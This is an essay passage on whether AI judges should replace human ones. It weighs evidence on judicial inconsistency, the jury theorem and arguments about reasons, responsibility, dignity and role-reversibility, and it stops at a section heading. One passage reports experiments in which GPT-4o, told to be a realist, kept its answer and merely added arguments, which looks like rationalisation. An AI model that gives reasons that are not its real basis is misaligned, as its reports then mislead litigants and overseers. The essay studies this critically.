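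Bail decisions vary as well. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases in Harris County, the same magistrate decided them the same way 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. The 55% is surprisingly low, because the magistrates refused release so often that two people refusing at the same rate at random would agree about 71% of the time. The matched cases were therefore probably more contentious than most.

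Every candidate in a Polish examination for future judges received the same case, so differences between cases can't explain the variation in the sentences they gave. The 232 candidates had six and a half hours to read a court file of more than 100 pages and write a sentencing judgment. The University of Cambridge reports that 54% gave the offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. The prison sentences ranged from a few months to several years. Experienced judges might agree more than these candidates, who were trying to impress examiners.

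The most famous evidence that judges are inconsistent is less reliable. A study of more than 1,000 parole decisions by eight Israeli judges found that they granted 65% of requests after a food break, and that the rate fell to nearly zero before the next one (Columbia Business School, 2011). Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell, thought at the time that this "hungry judge" effect was too neat. He told Scientific American for *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* that he suspected the judges had chosen the order of their cases.

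Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon published a similar reply. They pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, so the refusals before each break may reflect who was being heard. A later analysis suggested that the pattern could also arise because favourable decisions take longer and a judge is unlikely to start a long case just before lunch. Hunger may have had little effect. In any case, the original study concerns the same judge at different times of day, and the differences between judges in San Francisco are a much bigger problem.

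### Whether the median is good enough

Someone who thinks the median judge is good enough may not care if an AI is a few percentage points more accurate. Nobody dismisses a judge who gets 80% of cases right just because another judge gets 88% right.

But courts tolerate that difference because there is only one 88% judge, and she can't hear every case. A court can run enough copies of an AI to hear them all, so keeping the 80% judge means getting some cases wrong that the court could have got right.

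"Good enough" also has to refer to some level of quality, but the median is only a rank. Even a court where every judge is terrible has a median judge. Hasday discusses the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges' decisions. In 2005, a federal appeals court noted that its panels had reversed the Board in whole or in part in 40% of cases over the past year, and said that adjudication at that level had "fallen below the minimum standards of legal justice". Hasday cites an estimate that each Board member decides about five appeals per working day. The median member may do as well as anyone could at that speed and still not decide appeals well enough for the people facing deportation.

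Even if the typical judge is good, defendants assigned to a worse judge don't benefit. In Rambachan's study, at least a fifth of the busy New York bail judges made systematic errors in ranking defendants by risk.

The claim is most convincing when the stakes are low. If a human judge gets 80% of parking disputes right and an AI gets 85%, a city might reasonably decide that the improvement isn't worth the trouble of switching. But people also seem most willing to let a machine decide minor cases, which makes the claim less useful to defenders of human judges.

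A defender could reply that replacing judges has other drawbacks, such as losing public trust or the value of being judged by a human. That may well be right, but then those drawbacks are the reason for keeping human judges, and the median judge's accuracy only determines how many right decisions we would give up to avoid them.

### When the typical decision is the right one

The claim that typical decisions help to settle what is right is plausible in cases like the tenant's six weeks, where it is hard to say what "right" could mean without looking at what judges generally do. Suppose nearly every judge gives people in her position four to eight weeks, and hers gives her two days. The statute may permit two days, but she can still complain that the court treated her worse than others in the same situation.

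This claim needs a definition of "typical". In Hasday's example, three appeal judges stand at 8, 7 and 3 on an ideological scale, so their median is 7 and their average is 6. Hasday thinks the average is usually the more accurate place to set a precedent, because it takes account of every judge's view and tends to attract the fewest objections. Someone else might prefer the median because it has majority support. Knowing the judges' opinions isn't enough to decide which is right.

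In the University of Haifa study *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the same two fictional offenders, one for rape and one for violence. The correct sentence was unknown, so the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did, and every model was closer to the judges' average than the judges were. The study suggests that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges, because a system that does better by this minimal standard will be closer to any plausible correct answer.

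That inference works only under certain conditions. Let *T* be the correct sentence, *M* the judges' average and *V* the variance of their sentences. If a model always gives the sentence *m*, then

judges' average squared error = *V* + (*M* − *T*)²

model's squared error = (*m* − *T*)²

If the model gives exactly the judges' average, so that *m* = *M*, its squared error is smaller than the judges' average squared error wherever the correct sentence lies, because it removes the spread in their sentences. A model that is only close to the average may have a larger error than the judges. Suppose the judges average 6 years with a variance of 4, and the model always gives 7.5 years. The model's squared distance from the average is 2.25, so it is closer to the average than the judges typically are. But if the correct sentence is 5 years, the judges' average squared error is 5 and the model's is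 6.25, so the model is less accurate than the judges even though it is more consistent.

A consistent system can also lean to one side. For SCOWstats' *An AI Justice at the Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2025), Google's NotebookLM compared the briefs in cases from two of the court's terms. In all six public defender cases, it rated the defenders' briefs more persuasive than the state's, but the court's majority sided with the defenders in only one. Six cases are too few to show whether NotebookLM or the court was leaning. Cox (2026) argues more broadly that uncertainty about what is right undermines the claim that machines make better decisions. That uncertainty equally undermines any claim that the typical judge is right, unless a decision is right because it is typical.

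The asylum courts show the problem with going that far. Judges granted more than half of asylum claims for part of President Biden's term. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that they were denying 94% by June 2026. By then, 279 of the 735 judges serving in late 2024 had been fired or had resigned. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that President Trump removed judges with high grant rates. The agency that runs the courts announced in October that it had hired over 300 permanent judges in a year, a record, and said they were committed to deciding "fairly, expeditiously, and uniformly" (EOIR, 2026).

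The changes in personnel don't account for the whole shift. Grant rates were already falling under Biden, and the types of case and the government's policies also changed. The judges who stayed became stricter too. Of 130 who served throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters were denying a larger share of claims by the end, and their denial rates had risen by an average of 33 percentage points.

If the typical decision were right by definition, a government could make it right to refuse a refugee by replacing enough judges, even though the refugee's claim to be in danger would be as true as before. So typical decisions may help define what is right, but only where the law leaves a real choice, such as the number of weeks before an eviction, and where nobody has chosen the judges for how they would decide.

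Even within those limits, this is a weak reason to keep human judges. If the right number of weeks is whatever judges typically give, a machine that accurately predicts that number will be right more often than most judges.

### A majority that beats its members

Predicting what most judges would decide can also be useful when the right answer doesn't depend on judges. The jury theorem, published by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, explains why. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the members of a group decide independently, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

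Take nine judges who are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are, so its chance is

Σ (from *k* = 5 to 9) C(9, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(9 − *k*) ≈ 0.98,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. Each judge is wrong in one case in five, and the majority in one case in fifty. The unequal judges in the nine-judge court do almost as well. If their errors were independent, their majority would be right in about 97.8% of cases, which is better than even the 94% judge. An AI that learned to predict that majority could therefore outperform every judge it learned from.

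Hasday proposes a robot judge that would predict how each qualified human judge would rule in a case and then issue the ruling most of them would give. He sets four conditions: the decision is between two alternatives, there is a defined set of equally qualified judges, each judge decides independently, and each is equally likely to get the case. He thinks a motion to dismiss a lawsuit in an American federal trial court meets all four. A commercial service, Pre/Dicta, already predicts how individual judges will rule on such motions.

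Predictions come as probabilities, so the typical judge's decision can depend on how they are combined. Suppose judges A and B each have a two-thirds chance of granting a motion, and judge C is certain to deny it. Counting each judge's more likely vote gives a two-to-one majority for granting. But if the court assigned one of the three at random, the chance of a denial would be 5/9. Hasday prefers the random-assignment method in theory, though he admits that it may give too much weight to judges who are easy to predict.

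The predictions will also sometimes be wrong. Suppose the AI identifies the majority's answer 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to whether the majority is right. It then reaches the right result in about 88% of cases, which is well above the median judge but below the best one.

A more serious problem is that judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hasday's independence condition is about how judges reach their decisions, and a judge who sits alone meets it. The theorem needs a stronger condition, that one judge's error doesn't make another's more likely. Nine judges who sit alone can still all be misled by the same brief. Suppose that all nine are misled in one case in ten and that each is right in about 89% of the rest, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is then right in about 90% of cases instead of 98%, and adding a thousand more judges would not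 raise it above 90%.

If the typical judge is more likely to be wrong than right on some question, a majority of such judges is even more likely to be wrong. In the car-accident experiment, 22 of the 48 judges applying South Dakota's standard, or 46%, reached the answer scored as correct. A majority of nine judges like them would reach it only about 40% of the time. By that measure, an AI that correctly predicted the majority's answer would be wrong more often than a judge picked at random.

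The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI that predicts the majority's decision would be more accurate than every judge, but it does show that the typical judge and the typical decision are different standards. In the nine-judge court, the median judge is right 80% of the time, while the accuracy of the decision most of the nine would make could be anywhere from below 80% to nearly 100%, depending on how their errors overlap.

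Such an AI would also need human judges to keep deciding cases. If they stopped, it would have no new decisions to learn from and would continue to predict what judges used to think. This is a reason to keep enough judges to supply new decisions, but that would take fewer judges than deciding every case.

### Higher and lower bars

The median is one of several possible standards. A cautious court might require an AI to match its best judge, who scores 94%. That would hold the AI to a standard the court doesn't apply to eight of its nine judges, and until an AI met it, the court would keep judges who average 78.7%. This might be justified for a short trial period, or if the AI's errors were much harder to correct. Under the capability premise, an AI will eventually meet this standard too.

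The worst judge whom the court tolerates is too low a standard for an AI, even though it may seem unfair to reject an AI that gets 61% of cases right when a human who gets 60% right may sit. The weak judge hears only a ninth of the cases, whereas an AI could hear all of them. Replacing the whole bench with that AI would reduce the court's right decisions from 708 to 549. A court may also keep its weakest judge because the power to remove bad judges can be used to remove inconvenient ones, which is no reason to think that 60% is acceptable.

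For a litigant, the most relevant comparison is with the judge who would actually hear the case. Suppose a small town's only judge is the one who is right 68% of the time. An AI that is right 75% of the time is worse than the median judge in the country, but it would still decide seven more cases in every hundred correctly there. Hasday suggests testing AI judges on, for example, the Board of Immigration Appeals, and he thinks they could well prove more accurate than its overworked members. The same AI might be a bad replacement for a careful court that has time to read.

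For some people, the alternative to an AI judge is no hearing at all. A tenant who wants an order to repair her boiler may give up if she can't get a court date until spring, which in practice means the landlord wins. If tenants deserve to win 70% of such disputes, doing nothing gives the right result in 30% of them, and nearly any AI would improve on that. But the state helps determine how low this standard is, because a government that refuses to pay for judges can make almost any AI look like an improvement. The comparison should therefore also include what the same court could do with a reasonable budget.

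### A median partly made by AI

These comparisons depend on measuring human and AI performance separately, which is becoming harder. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) traces judges' open use of AI in rulings to Colombia in 2023 and gives later examples from the United States, Britain, India and elsewhere. Any judge can consult a model while drafting an opinion, and may have no duty to disclose it.

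AI advice can change what judges do. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions under Virginia's risk score. Recommending an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11% more likely for fraud and 6% more likely for larceny. The typical sentence in Virginia therefore now depends partly on the tool.

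If judges rely on an AI heavily enough, comparing it with the median judge no longer tests its accuracy. Suppose the nine judges sign whatever the 81% AI drafts. Every judge then scores 81%, so the AI matches the median. If they had trusted an AI that gets only 70% right, the median would have dropped to 70%, and that AI would have passed too. The benefit of a majority would also disappear, because nine judges who copy the same answer are right or wrong together.

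Something similar has already happened without AI. The United States Sentencing Guidelines recommend a range of prison terms for federal crimes, and their drafters based them largely on sentencing practice in 10,000 past cases. The guidelines are now advisory, but judges still have to start from them. Hasday points out that, as a result, no one can know what the median sentence would have been without them.

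If courts had judges decide a random sample of cases without AI, as a safeguard against its errors, they could also measure how good the judges are. They would have to start before reliance on AI becomes routine, because judges who are used to an AI draft may do worse without one, which would make the AI look better than it is. Even a good measurement would be of limited use if nearly every judge works with AI. The choice for most litigants would then be between an AI judge and a human who has read the AI's answer, and the unaided judge's 80% applies to neither.

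## The judge's reasons and responsibility

If a human judge and an AI judge both give the tenant six weeks, with the same written reasons, accuracy can't explain why she should care which of them decided. The third ground for keeping human judges is that a human decision has value whatever the outcome. Part of that value may lie in how one person treats another, but several writers look for it in the judge alone, whether in the reasons that actually led to the decision, the judge's responsibility for it, or the standing of the office.

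Value of this sort is non-instrumental, which can mean three different things. Something has value in itself if it is good in all circumstances, as happiness may be. Something has value as an end if people reasonably care about it for its own sake, even though its value depends on its history or its relation to other things. A grandmother's wedding ring has this kind of value, and an identical ring from a shop wouldn't replace it. Third, something can be a necessary part of something else, as consent is of a marriage. In the same way, a verdict may not count as a judgment unless someone has judged the case.

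Few arguments about judges need the claim that human judgment is valuable in itself, since few people think that a judge's deliberation would be good in an otherwise empty universe. Most rely on the other two claims. The claim about necessary parts is the easier one to defend, but alone it gives little reason to keep human judges. If the court renamed its AI rulings "determinations", the tenant would still have to leave in six weeks. A defender of human judges also has to explain why a legal system should use judgments rather than determinations, and that reason may turn out to be about results.

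Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, argues that using algorithms to decide hard cases in the appeal courts of countries such as England and the United States would replace the practice of judging instead of improving it. Lucy calls this proposal "not a game-changing intervention, but a game-ending one". Even if that is true, people sometimes have good reason to replace a practice, so Lucy also needs to show that judging has virtues its replacement would lack, and argues that it does.

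### The Martian and the syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, grants that an AI judge might one day write exactly what a good human judge would have written. The objection is meant to survive any amount of progress. It runs as follows:

1. In any legal system worth having, a valid decision needs a normative rationale as well as the right outcome. That is, its basis must be the kind of thing that could justify it, such as a rule or a precedent.
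2. An AI system reaches its output through correlations in data.
3. A correlation can predict or explain a decision, but it isn't even an attempt to justify one.
4. So an AI judge's decision lacks the required rationale, even if every word matches the human judge's.

Two imaginary creatures illustrate the third step. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's Martian is so good at physics that it can predict the Dow Jones's close days ahead by following particles, without any idea of what a broker is. In a world that ran entirely on physical laws, it could also predict the ink marks on a judge's ruling. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds the syntax monster, which knows every statistical pattern in everything ever written and can predict the judge's ruling word for word from the parties' papers.

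Suppose courts appoint these creatures as judges, and one of them rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. Tom asks why. The Martian can say only that the particles were arranged so that a human court's printer would have printed this result. The monster can say only that these characters tend to follow those. Neither answer gives Tom a reason why he ought to pay, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could fairly leave "with a chuckle". By contrast, an economist's market forecast already rests on causes and correlations, so the monster could take over that job without anything being lost.

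The standard for a rationale is very low, since the reasons needn't be good. A judge who mechanically applies a silly rule meets the standard, and so would a tyrant acting on a whim. So the argument doesn't idealise human judges or depend on whether judges should follow rules strictly.

Volokh would ask only that an AI judge offer reasons that support its result, not that it explain how it reached the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that onlookers could also write a justification for the Martian's ruling afterwards, but the ruling still wouldn't have been based on it. What a ruling is based on matters most where no answer was right beforehand. If the tenant's six weeks is the right answer, that is partly because it came from a process people could defend in advance, and a process that weighs reasons is easier to defend than one that tracks particles.

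Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument therefore works only if a valid decision must include the rationale and this is a good requirement for a legal system to have. He accepts that a legal system could exist without the requirement but argues that such a system would be objectionable.

He admits that juries are a problem for this view. They give no reasons, their members may have voted on different grounds, and they decide some of the most serious cases. He sketches one reply, that juries only find facts, for which correlations are good enough, but then an AI juror would be acceptable too. Another reply is that each juror has a normative basis but keeps it secret.

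Traffic lights raise a different difficulty. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says they make no legal demands, because the law itself demands that drivers stop at a red light. But a legislature could likewise require a tenant to leave on the date the system displays. He would presumably object that the system is then settling a question that calls for reasons. That objection seems right for the date of an eviction, but it is less convincing for the automated payment orders that many courts already issue, which he also condemns.

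### Whether a reasoning model only correlates

The claim that AI works by correlation is harder to assess now than it was in 2024. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's main example is a social media moderation system that predicts which posts a human moderator would flag, and flags them. Developers can improve its predictions with better data, such as people's judgments that a post breaks the rule against hate speech instead of their judgments that it contains hate speech. But the system is still only predicting. On this view, when people say that an AI system "decides", they mean that it predicts what humans will regard as correct.

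That describes a content filter well. Today's leading language models also begin by learning to predict text, but developers then train them further, partly by rewarding answers that pass a check, and the models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. When one proves an open conjecture, it has no human proof to reproduce. Someone who asks why line 40 of the proof holds can be told that it follows from lines 12 and 31, which is a reason even though statistical calculation produced every symbol.

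A model deciding an eviction might write that the landlord's claim fails because the notice was a day short and a short notice is void. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would say that correlations produced those sentences too, so they are still the real basis for the decision. But brain cells produce a human judge's sentences, and nobody concludes from this that electrical activity is the real basis for the judge's decision.

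He replies that a computer's circuits correspond to brain cells, and its statistical processing corresponds to the conscious reasoning that arises from them in a human. He adds that human reasoning can't be reduced to the activity of brain cells, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to the activity of circuits.

The reply assumes that the machine has no level above its statistics. That is plausible for a filter that outputs only "flag" or "don't flag". But when a model's conclusion depends on earlier steps of its own argument, that argument is an obvious candidate for the higher level. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also says that his case is compatible with machines that understand language, are conscious and engage in moral reasoning. It is hard to see why such a machine couldn't base its decision partly on a rule, and his standard requires only one.

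A model could still settle on a ruling for the landlord first and then compose the written argument to support it. Experimenters can partly test for this by changing the rule, or a step in the working, and checking whether the answer changes. Posner and Saran's experiments gave mixed evidence. GPT-5's answers changed with the governing rule, but GPT-4o, when told to be a realist, kept its answer and only added arguments, which looks a lot like rationalisation.

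An experiment of this sort can't prove that the rule was the model's reason rather than something that reliably accompanies the answer. But our evidence about human judges' reasons isn't much better. The judges in the war-crimes appeal, for example, never wrote that the defendant's character had influenced them.

By Ebrahimi Afrouzi's own account, a more capable AI couldn't satisfy him, but only because of what he counts as AI. He dismisses a system whose decisions really had a normative rationale as "purely fictional", with nothing to do with computers or data. His argument gives a good reason not to appoint a pure predictor. But a definition can't settle whether a model that reasons at length is a pure predictor. That depends on the model, and existing models already fit the description rather badly.

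### Human judges who can't explain themselves

Courts commonly expect judges to give reasons for important decisions, but don't require them from juries or for many routine rulings. When a judge gives reasons, the losing party can challenge the decision, others can compare their cases with it, and people can learn from it how to behave in future. These benefits are instrumental, and they depend on the judge stating the real reasons. Suppose a judge writes that a tenant wins because the notice was short, but was really moved by her tears. The next tenant given short notice may lose if she doesn't cry, and her lawyer, who relied on the earlier ruling, will have advised her badly.

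Here people want what Cox, in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls an "aligned explanation", in which the reasons that justify the decision match the reasons that produced it. Critics say machines can't supply one. A large model may be too complicated for anyone to follow, or people may follow it and still not see why the factors it uses should matter. Software that explains such a model usually builds a simpler one that approximates it, so the explanation never quite matches the original.

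Cox replies that good human judges often can't supply an aligned explanation either, because of normative uncertainty. This is uncertainty about what one ought to do, rather than about the facts.

Cox's example is an invented case. Turner, a security researcher, sees an empty self-driving car heading for a crowded intersection where a van full of law students has broken down. She hacks the car and forces it to the right, where it hits a cyclist, Primo, who sues her. On one view of the law, Primo should recover damages because Turner used him as a mere means of saving others. On another, she has a complete defence because she acted out of public necessity. On either view, the case is clear and the opposite result would be a serious wrong. The judge, Hugh Mann, thinks each view is 50% likely to be correct.

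| Ruling | If Primo's view is correct | If Turner's view is correct |
|---|---|---|
| For Primo | Right | Obviously wrong |
| For Turner | Obviously wrong | Right |
| For Turner, admitting a coin toss | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

Judge Mann has no more reason to rule for one side than the other, so he can rationally toss a coin. Suppose it comes up for Turner. If he mentions the coin in his opinion, he issues the ruling in the bottom row, which both views condemn because they agree that the case isn't evenly balanced. So he writes an ordinary opinion about public necessity and leaves out the coin. Although he has acted conscientiously throughout, his stated reasons don't match his real ones.

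Real judges are rarely so evenly divided, but Cox argues that the problem also arises when a judge leans one way or breaks the tie by asking who can better afford the loss. It remains to some extent even in easy cases, because when every view the judge takes seriously leads to the same result, the opinion doesn't show which view the judge would follow in the next hard case.

The example does depend on a legal culture in which opinions have to sound certain. Judges sometimes admit doubt, as Cox notes, and if they could do so more freely, they could align their explanations better. But as things stand, anyone who rejects AI judges for failing to give aligned explanations must also find fault with many careful human judges.

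Ebrahimi Afrouzi's demand is weaker, so Cox's reply is less effective against it. Judge Mann's opinion has some normative basis, since it rests on a legal doctrine that he takes seriously. But a coin toss settled the choice between Turner and Primo, and the Martian could have given a complete account of that. If the decision still has a normative rationale because legal argument narrowed the options to two, then a model's decision should also count as having one when its calculations pass through legal rules on the way to an answer.

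Normative uncertainty is also a problem for people who favour machines. They often argue that people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox objects that somebody then has to specify what "better" means, and often nobody knows. Building one objective into the machine ignores how much is at stake if that objective is wrong.

Suppose a court is 60% sure that the law lets a landlord evict at once and 40% sure that the tenant is entitled to a hearing first. Count a needless hearing as 1 unit of wrong and an unlawful eviction as 10. The expected wrong is then

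evicting at once: 0.4 × 10 = 4

holding a hearing: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

A judge who keeps both possibilities in mind holds the hearing. A machine that follows only the likelier view evicts every time. (The units are invented, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can compare wrongs across rival moral theories in this way.)

Better engineering could meet this part of the objection. Cox points out that engineers are already working on systems that remain uncertain about their own objectives, and a language model can at least describe both views of the law and weigh them. But it may not do so, as GPT-5's uniform advice to break the contract suggests.

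The remaining question would be how many cases one choice should settle. A rule written into software resolves the uncertainty for thousands of cases at once, while a judge can resolve it in one case and think again in the next. Cox favours a general rule for self-driving cars, because there is no time to deliberate before a crash. Courts, however, may exist partly to decide hard cases one at a time. Cox offers no general answer, and her argument isn't strictly one for human judges, since an AI judge could also consider each case afresh.

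### Someone to answer for the decision

Even if an AI judge had perfectly good reasons, people might still want somebody to be responsible for the decision. A responsible judge can answer questions about the ruling and defend it or take it back. The judge can also feel how serious it is to evict a family, and the family can blame the judge if the ruling was careless. These features are instrumentally valuable because people who expect criticism tend to take more care. The non-instrumental version of the argument depends on responsibility being valuable as an end, so that the family loses something if nobody is responsible for the eviction order, even when the order is correct.

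In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons argue that people tolerate some secrecy in court, such as private jury deliberations and rulings that judges don't explain, because the procedures are trustworthy and we can find an individual who is responsible for the decision. They argue that we can't do this with an algorithm.

American law limits this responsibility. Judicial immunity protects judges from suits for damages over their rulings, even if they acted maliciously or exceeded their authority. It doesn't apply if the act wasn't judicial in nature or the judge clearly lacked all jurisdiction. Courts apply this immunity routinely. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a suit against judges on this ground.

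Two months later a federal court in Nevada applied it to a judge accused of leaving a decision to AI. The dispute began in August 2023, when a Nevada family judge, Mari Parlade, denied five motions that T. Matthew Phillips had filed in his divorce. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade called the motions frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules require. Phillips said the heading was there but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that software had read his papers and that no human had checked the result. He sued, arguing that a judge who hands over all her decision-making hasn't performed a judicial act and so has no immunity.

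Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed Phillips's suit on August 12, 2026, and barred him from bringing it again. Berman (2026) reproduces the reasoning in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*. To decide whether an act is judicial, a court asks whether it is a normal judicial function, took place in the judge's chambers, concerned a case before the judge, and arose from dealings with the judge in an official capacity. Navarro held that issuing a ruling "is clearly a normal judicial function", and Phillips hadn't alleged that anything happened outside chambers.

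She didn't find that Parlade had used AI, and Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* makes clear that she also didn't hold that a judge may lawfully delegate a decision to AI.

Still, the ruling is awkward for anyone who thinks the law already treats a judge's own thinking as a necessary part of a judgment. Navarro took at face value the claim that no human thought went into the decision, and the decision still counted as a judicial act. None of the four questions is about the judge's thinking, and that is sensible, because otherwise every losing party could sue and demand to know how the judge had reached the decision. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is about whether a ruling is valid, and an appeal court deciding that could ask other questions.

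Because of immunity, human judges mostly can't be held liable for their mistakes. This also rules out the simplest version of the responsibility argument, that a judge can be held liable and a machine can't. Judges do face appeal, discipline and criticism. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that a Georgia appeal court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law. An appeal court could overturn an AI judge's decree just as easily, but nobody would have to take the blame.

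An episode from 2025 comes closer to what defenders of human judges want, because two federal judges had to answer for errors that their staff had introduced and they had failed to catch. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) recounts that the judges withdrew opinions containing invented citations. After a senator wrote to them, both explained the errors in letters. An intern had used generative AI in one case and a law clerk in the other.

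So people can hold a judge responsible for text that a machine produced. That helps courts that use AI assistance, but it weakens the case for having a human make the decision. If the tenant only needs somebody to answer for the order, the court could appoint an official to vouch for the AI judge's rulings. She could explain why the court trusts the system and apologise when it fails, but she couldn't give her own reasons for granting this tenant six weeks, because the AI judge made that decision. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), in February 2026 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, repeated a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". The panel seems to have had a similar point in mind.

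A more capable AI could meet some of these demands. It could answer the tenant's questions for as long as she liked, defend the six weeks, and change the order if she pointed out a mistake, which is more than most judges have time for. But nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system can feel anything, including the weight of a decision. The demand for someone to blame may be the hardest to meet, because people can switch off or retrain a careless system, but it isn't clear that either would hold it to account.

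Human judges also vary in how well they give reasons and take responsibility. A judge who decides bail in a brief video hearing may not feel very responsible for the decision, and the defendant may never learn the judge's name. If responsibility is the reason to keep human judges, courts should give them enough time to take it seriously.

### The dignity of the office

Tamez and Symons approach the judge's role through dignity. They set aside the dignity that every human has simply by being human, because technology can't reduce it. A judge's dignity is social, and depends on appointment, robes, public trust and how well the judge does the job. They imagine a stranger who spits near an appellate judge's feet without knowing who she is. He insults her as a person but doesn't affect her dignity as a judge.

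Much of this dignity comes from giving reasons. Judges interpret the law, keep bad evidence and arguments out, and explain their decisions. Tamez and Symons worry that if AI tools supply ready-made answers, judges will become overseers of machine output and their skills will decline. They add that judges who use such tools look passive if they follow the system's advice and may look defensive or irrational if they reject it.

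On Tamez and Symons's account, this value isn't intrinsic, because it depends on institutions and conventions. It could at most be valuable as an end, and much of what they say about trust and obedience makes it instrumental. The tenant might fairly ask why judges' standing should matter to her. Losing status is bad for judges, but she has no obvious duty to accept worse decisions to prevent it. Tamez and Symons themselves allow that it might be good if some social roles lost dignity.

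They consider the objection that fairer outcomes would be worth some loss of standing. They mainly answer that current tools offer too few benefits, because the tools rely on noisy data and tie judges to one philosophy of sentencing. Better AI would weaken that answer. They add that people must be able to question and object to decisions, but a capable AI judge could allow that too. Their proposals fit assisted judging much better. They ask for systems whose outputs can be explained and judges trained to challenge those outputs, and they don't want courts to do without AI.

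They also doubt that AI can replace a trusted colleague, who does more than offer another opinion. A colleague pushes the judge to reconsider, and the judge feels some pressure to respond. That may be true of many judges now, but it is a claim about psychology, and judges might feel the same pressure from a persuasive enough model.

### What a judge has to be able to do

Another argument for human judges concerns the abilities the work requires. A trial judge needs social skills to calm an angry hearing, notice that a witness has misunderstood a question, and test a story against what people are generally like. The judge also needs the legal skill to find the right rule and apply it to messy facts, and must be able to justify the result. Some defenders of human judges believe that AI differs in kind from people in all of these abilities, so no amount of computing power would close the gap.

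If these abilities are matters of performance, courts can test for them, much as Volokh proposed for fact-finding, and a system that passed would meet the argument's requirement. The argument would then belong under the first ground, accuracy.

The claim of a difference in kind has to rest on understanding instead. It draws on a distinction, usually traced to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. A parrot trained to say "void" whenever a notice is a day short behaves in accordance with the rule on notices, but it doesn't follow the rule, because the rule means nothing to it. On this view, judging requires understanding, and an AI judge, however impressive, understands the law no more than the parrot does.

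But it is easy to show that the parrot doesn't understand the rule. It can't work out what happens if the landlord sends the notice by text message at five to midnight, or if the tenant has agreed to a shorter period. A system that could handle such cases, explain why the rule exists and identify when applying it would be unfair would be much harder to dismiss. Someone could still insist that the system understands nothing, but would then need a test of understanding that human judges pass and the system fails.

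Membership of a community might be such a test. According to Ebrahimi Afrouzi, the legal scholars Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen hold that only a member of a community can judge it. He answers that colonial judges did judge people from communities they didn't belong to. They did issue judgments, but the people subject to them often had good reason to resent being judged by outsiders. The tenant might similarly resent an AI judge that has never been cold, even if it understands the law on heating perfectly.

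## Being judged by a fellow human

An AI judge has never been cold and can't lose its home. The human judge who gives the tenant six weeks lives under the same housing law as she does, and another judge could order him out if he stopped paying his own rent. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, think this gives human judging a firmer defence than any argument about results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy, people who make binding decisions about others should themselves be open to such decisions. They call this condition role-reversibility.

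### Trading places

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens of a democracy are equals, so nobody may judge them from a position above them.
2. A judge stays on their level only if judge and litigant could trade places.
3. An AI system can't trade places with a tenant or a defendant, because it has no home or liberty to lose.
4. So people under an AI judge aren't governing themselves, however good its decisions are.

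The argument depends mostly on its second step, for which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson give two reasons. A judge who could be the next defendant will look at the current one and think "there but for the grace of God". And when people who live under a law apply it to one of their own, they are governing themselves. The first reason may matter only for its results, since a judge who thinks this way probably takes more care, and a sufficiently careful AI would then do just as well. Only the second is clearly about something other than results.

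Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect arguments based on outcomes to weaken. Their own argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so it would still hold against an AI that decided every eviction correctly. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors once it has robot defendants, and at that point their argument would no longer apply.

That condition could be too easy to meet. A legislature could make an AI system a legal person next year, give it a bank account and let people sue it. But a fine is no burden to a system that doesn't care about money, so the robot defendant would need to have something at stake. It is much harder to determine whether an AI system could have anything at stake than whether it can apply housing law.

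The appeal to equality also has a problem, because someone who cares about equality might prefer an AI judge. If one AI judge decides everybody's cases, the tenant, her landlord and the minister who wrote the housing law all have the same standing before it, and none of them has power over the others. A human judge, by contrast, is a citizen who has power over other citizens.

A defender of human judges can reply that the law leaves some choices open, and somebody's values have to settle them. If the AI's six weeks reflects how a company trained it, a few engineers have power over every tenant in the country, and tenants can't vote them out. This is a good objection to a court that buys a commercial model, but a weaker one to a court that trains its own under rules the public can debate and change.

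### A homeowner, a refugee, a company and a jury

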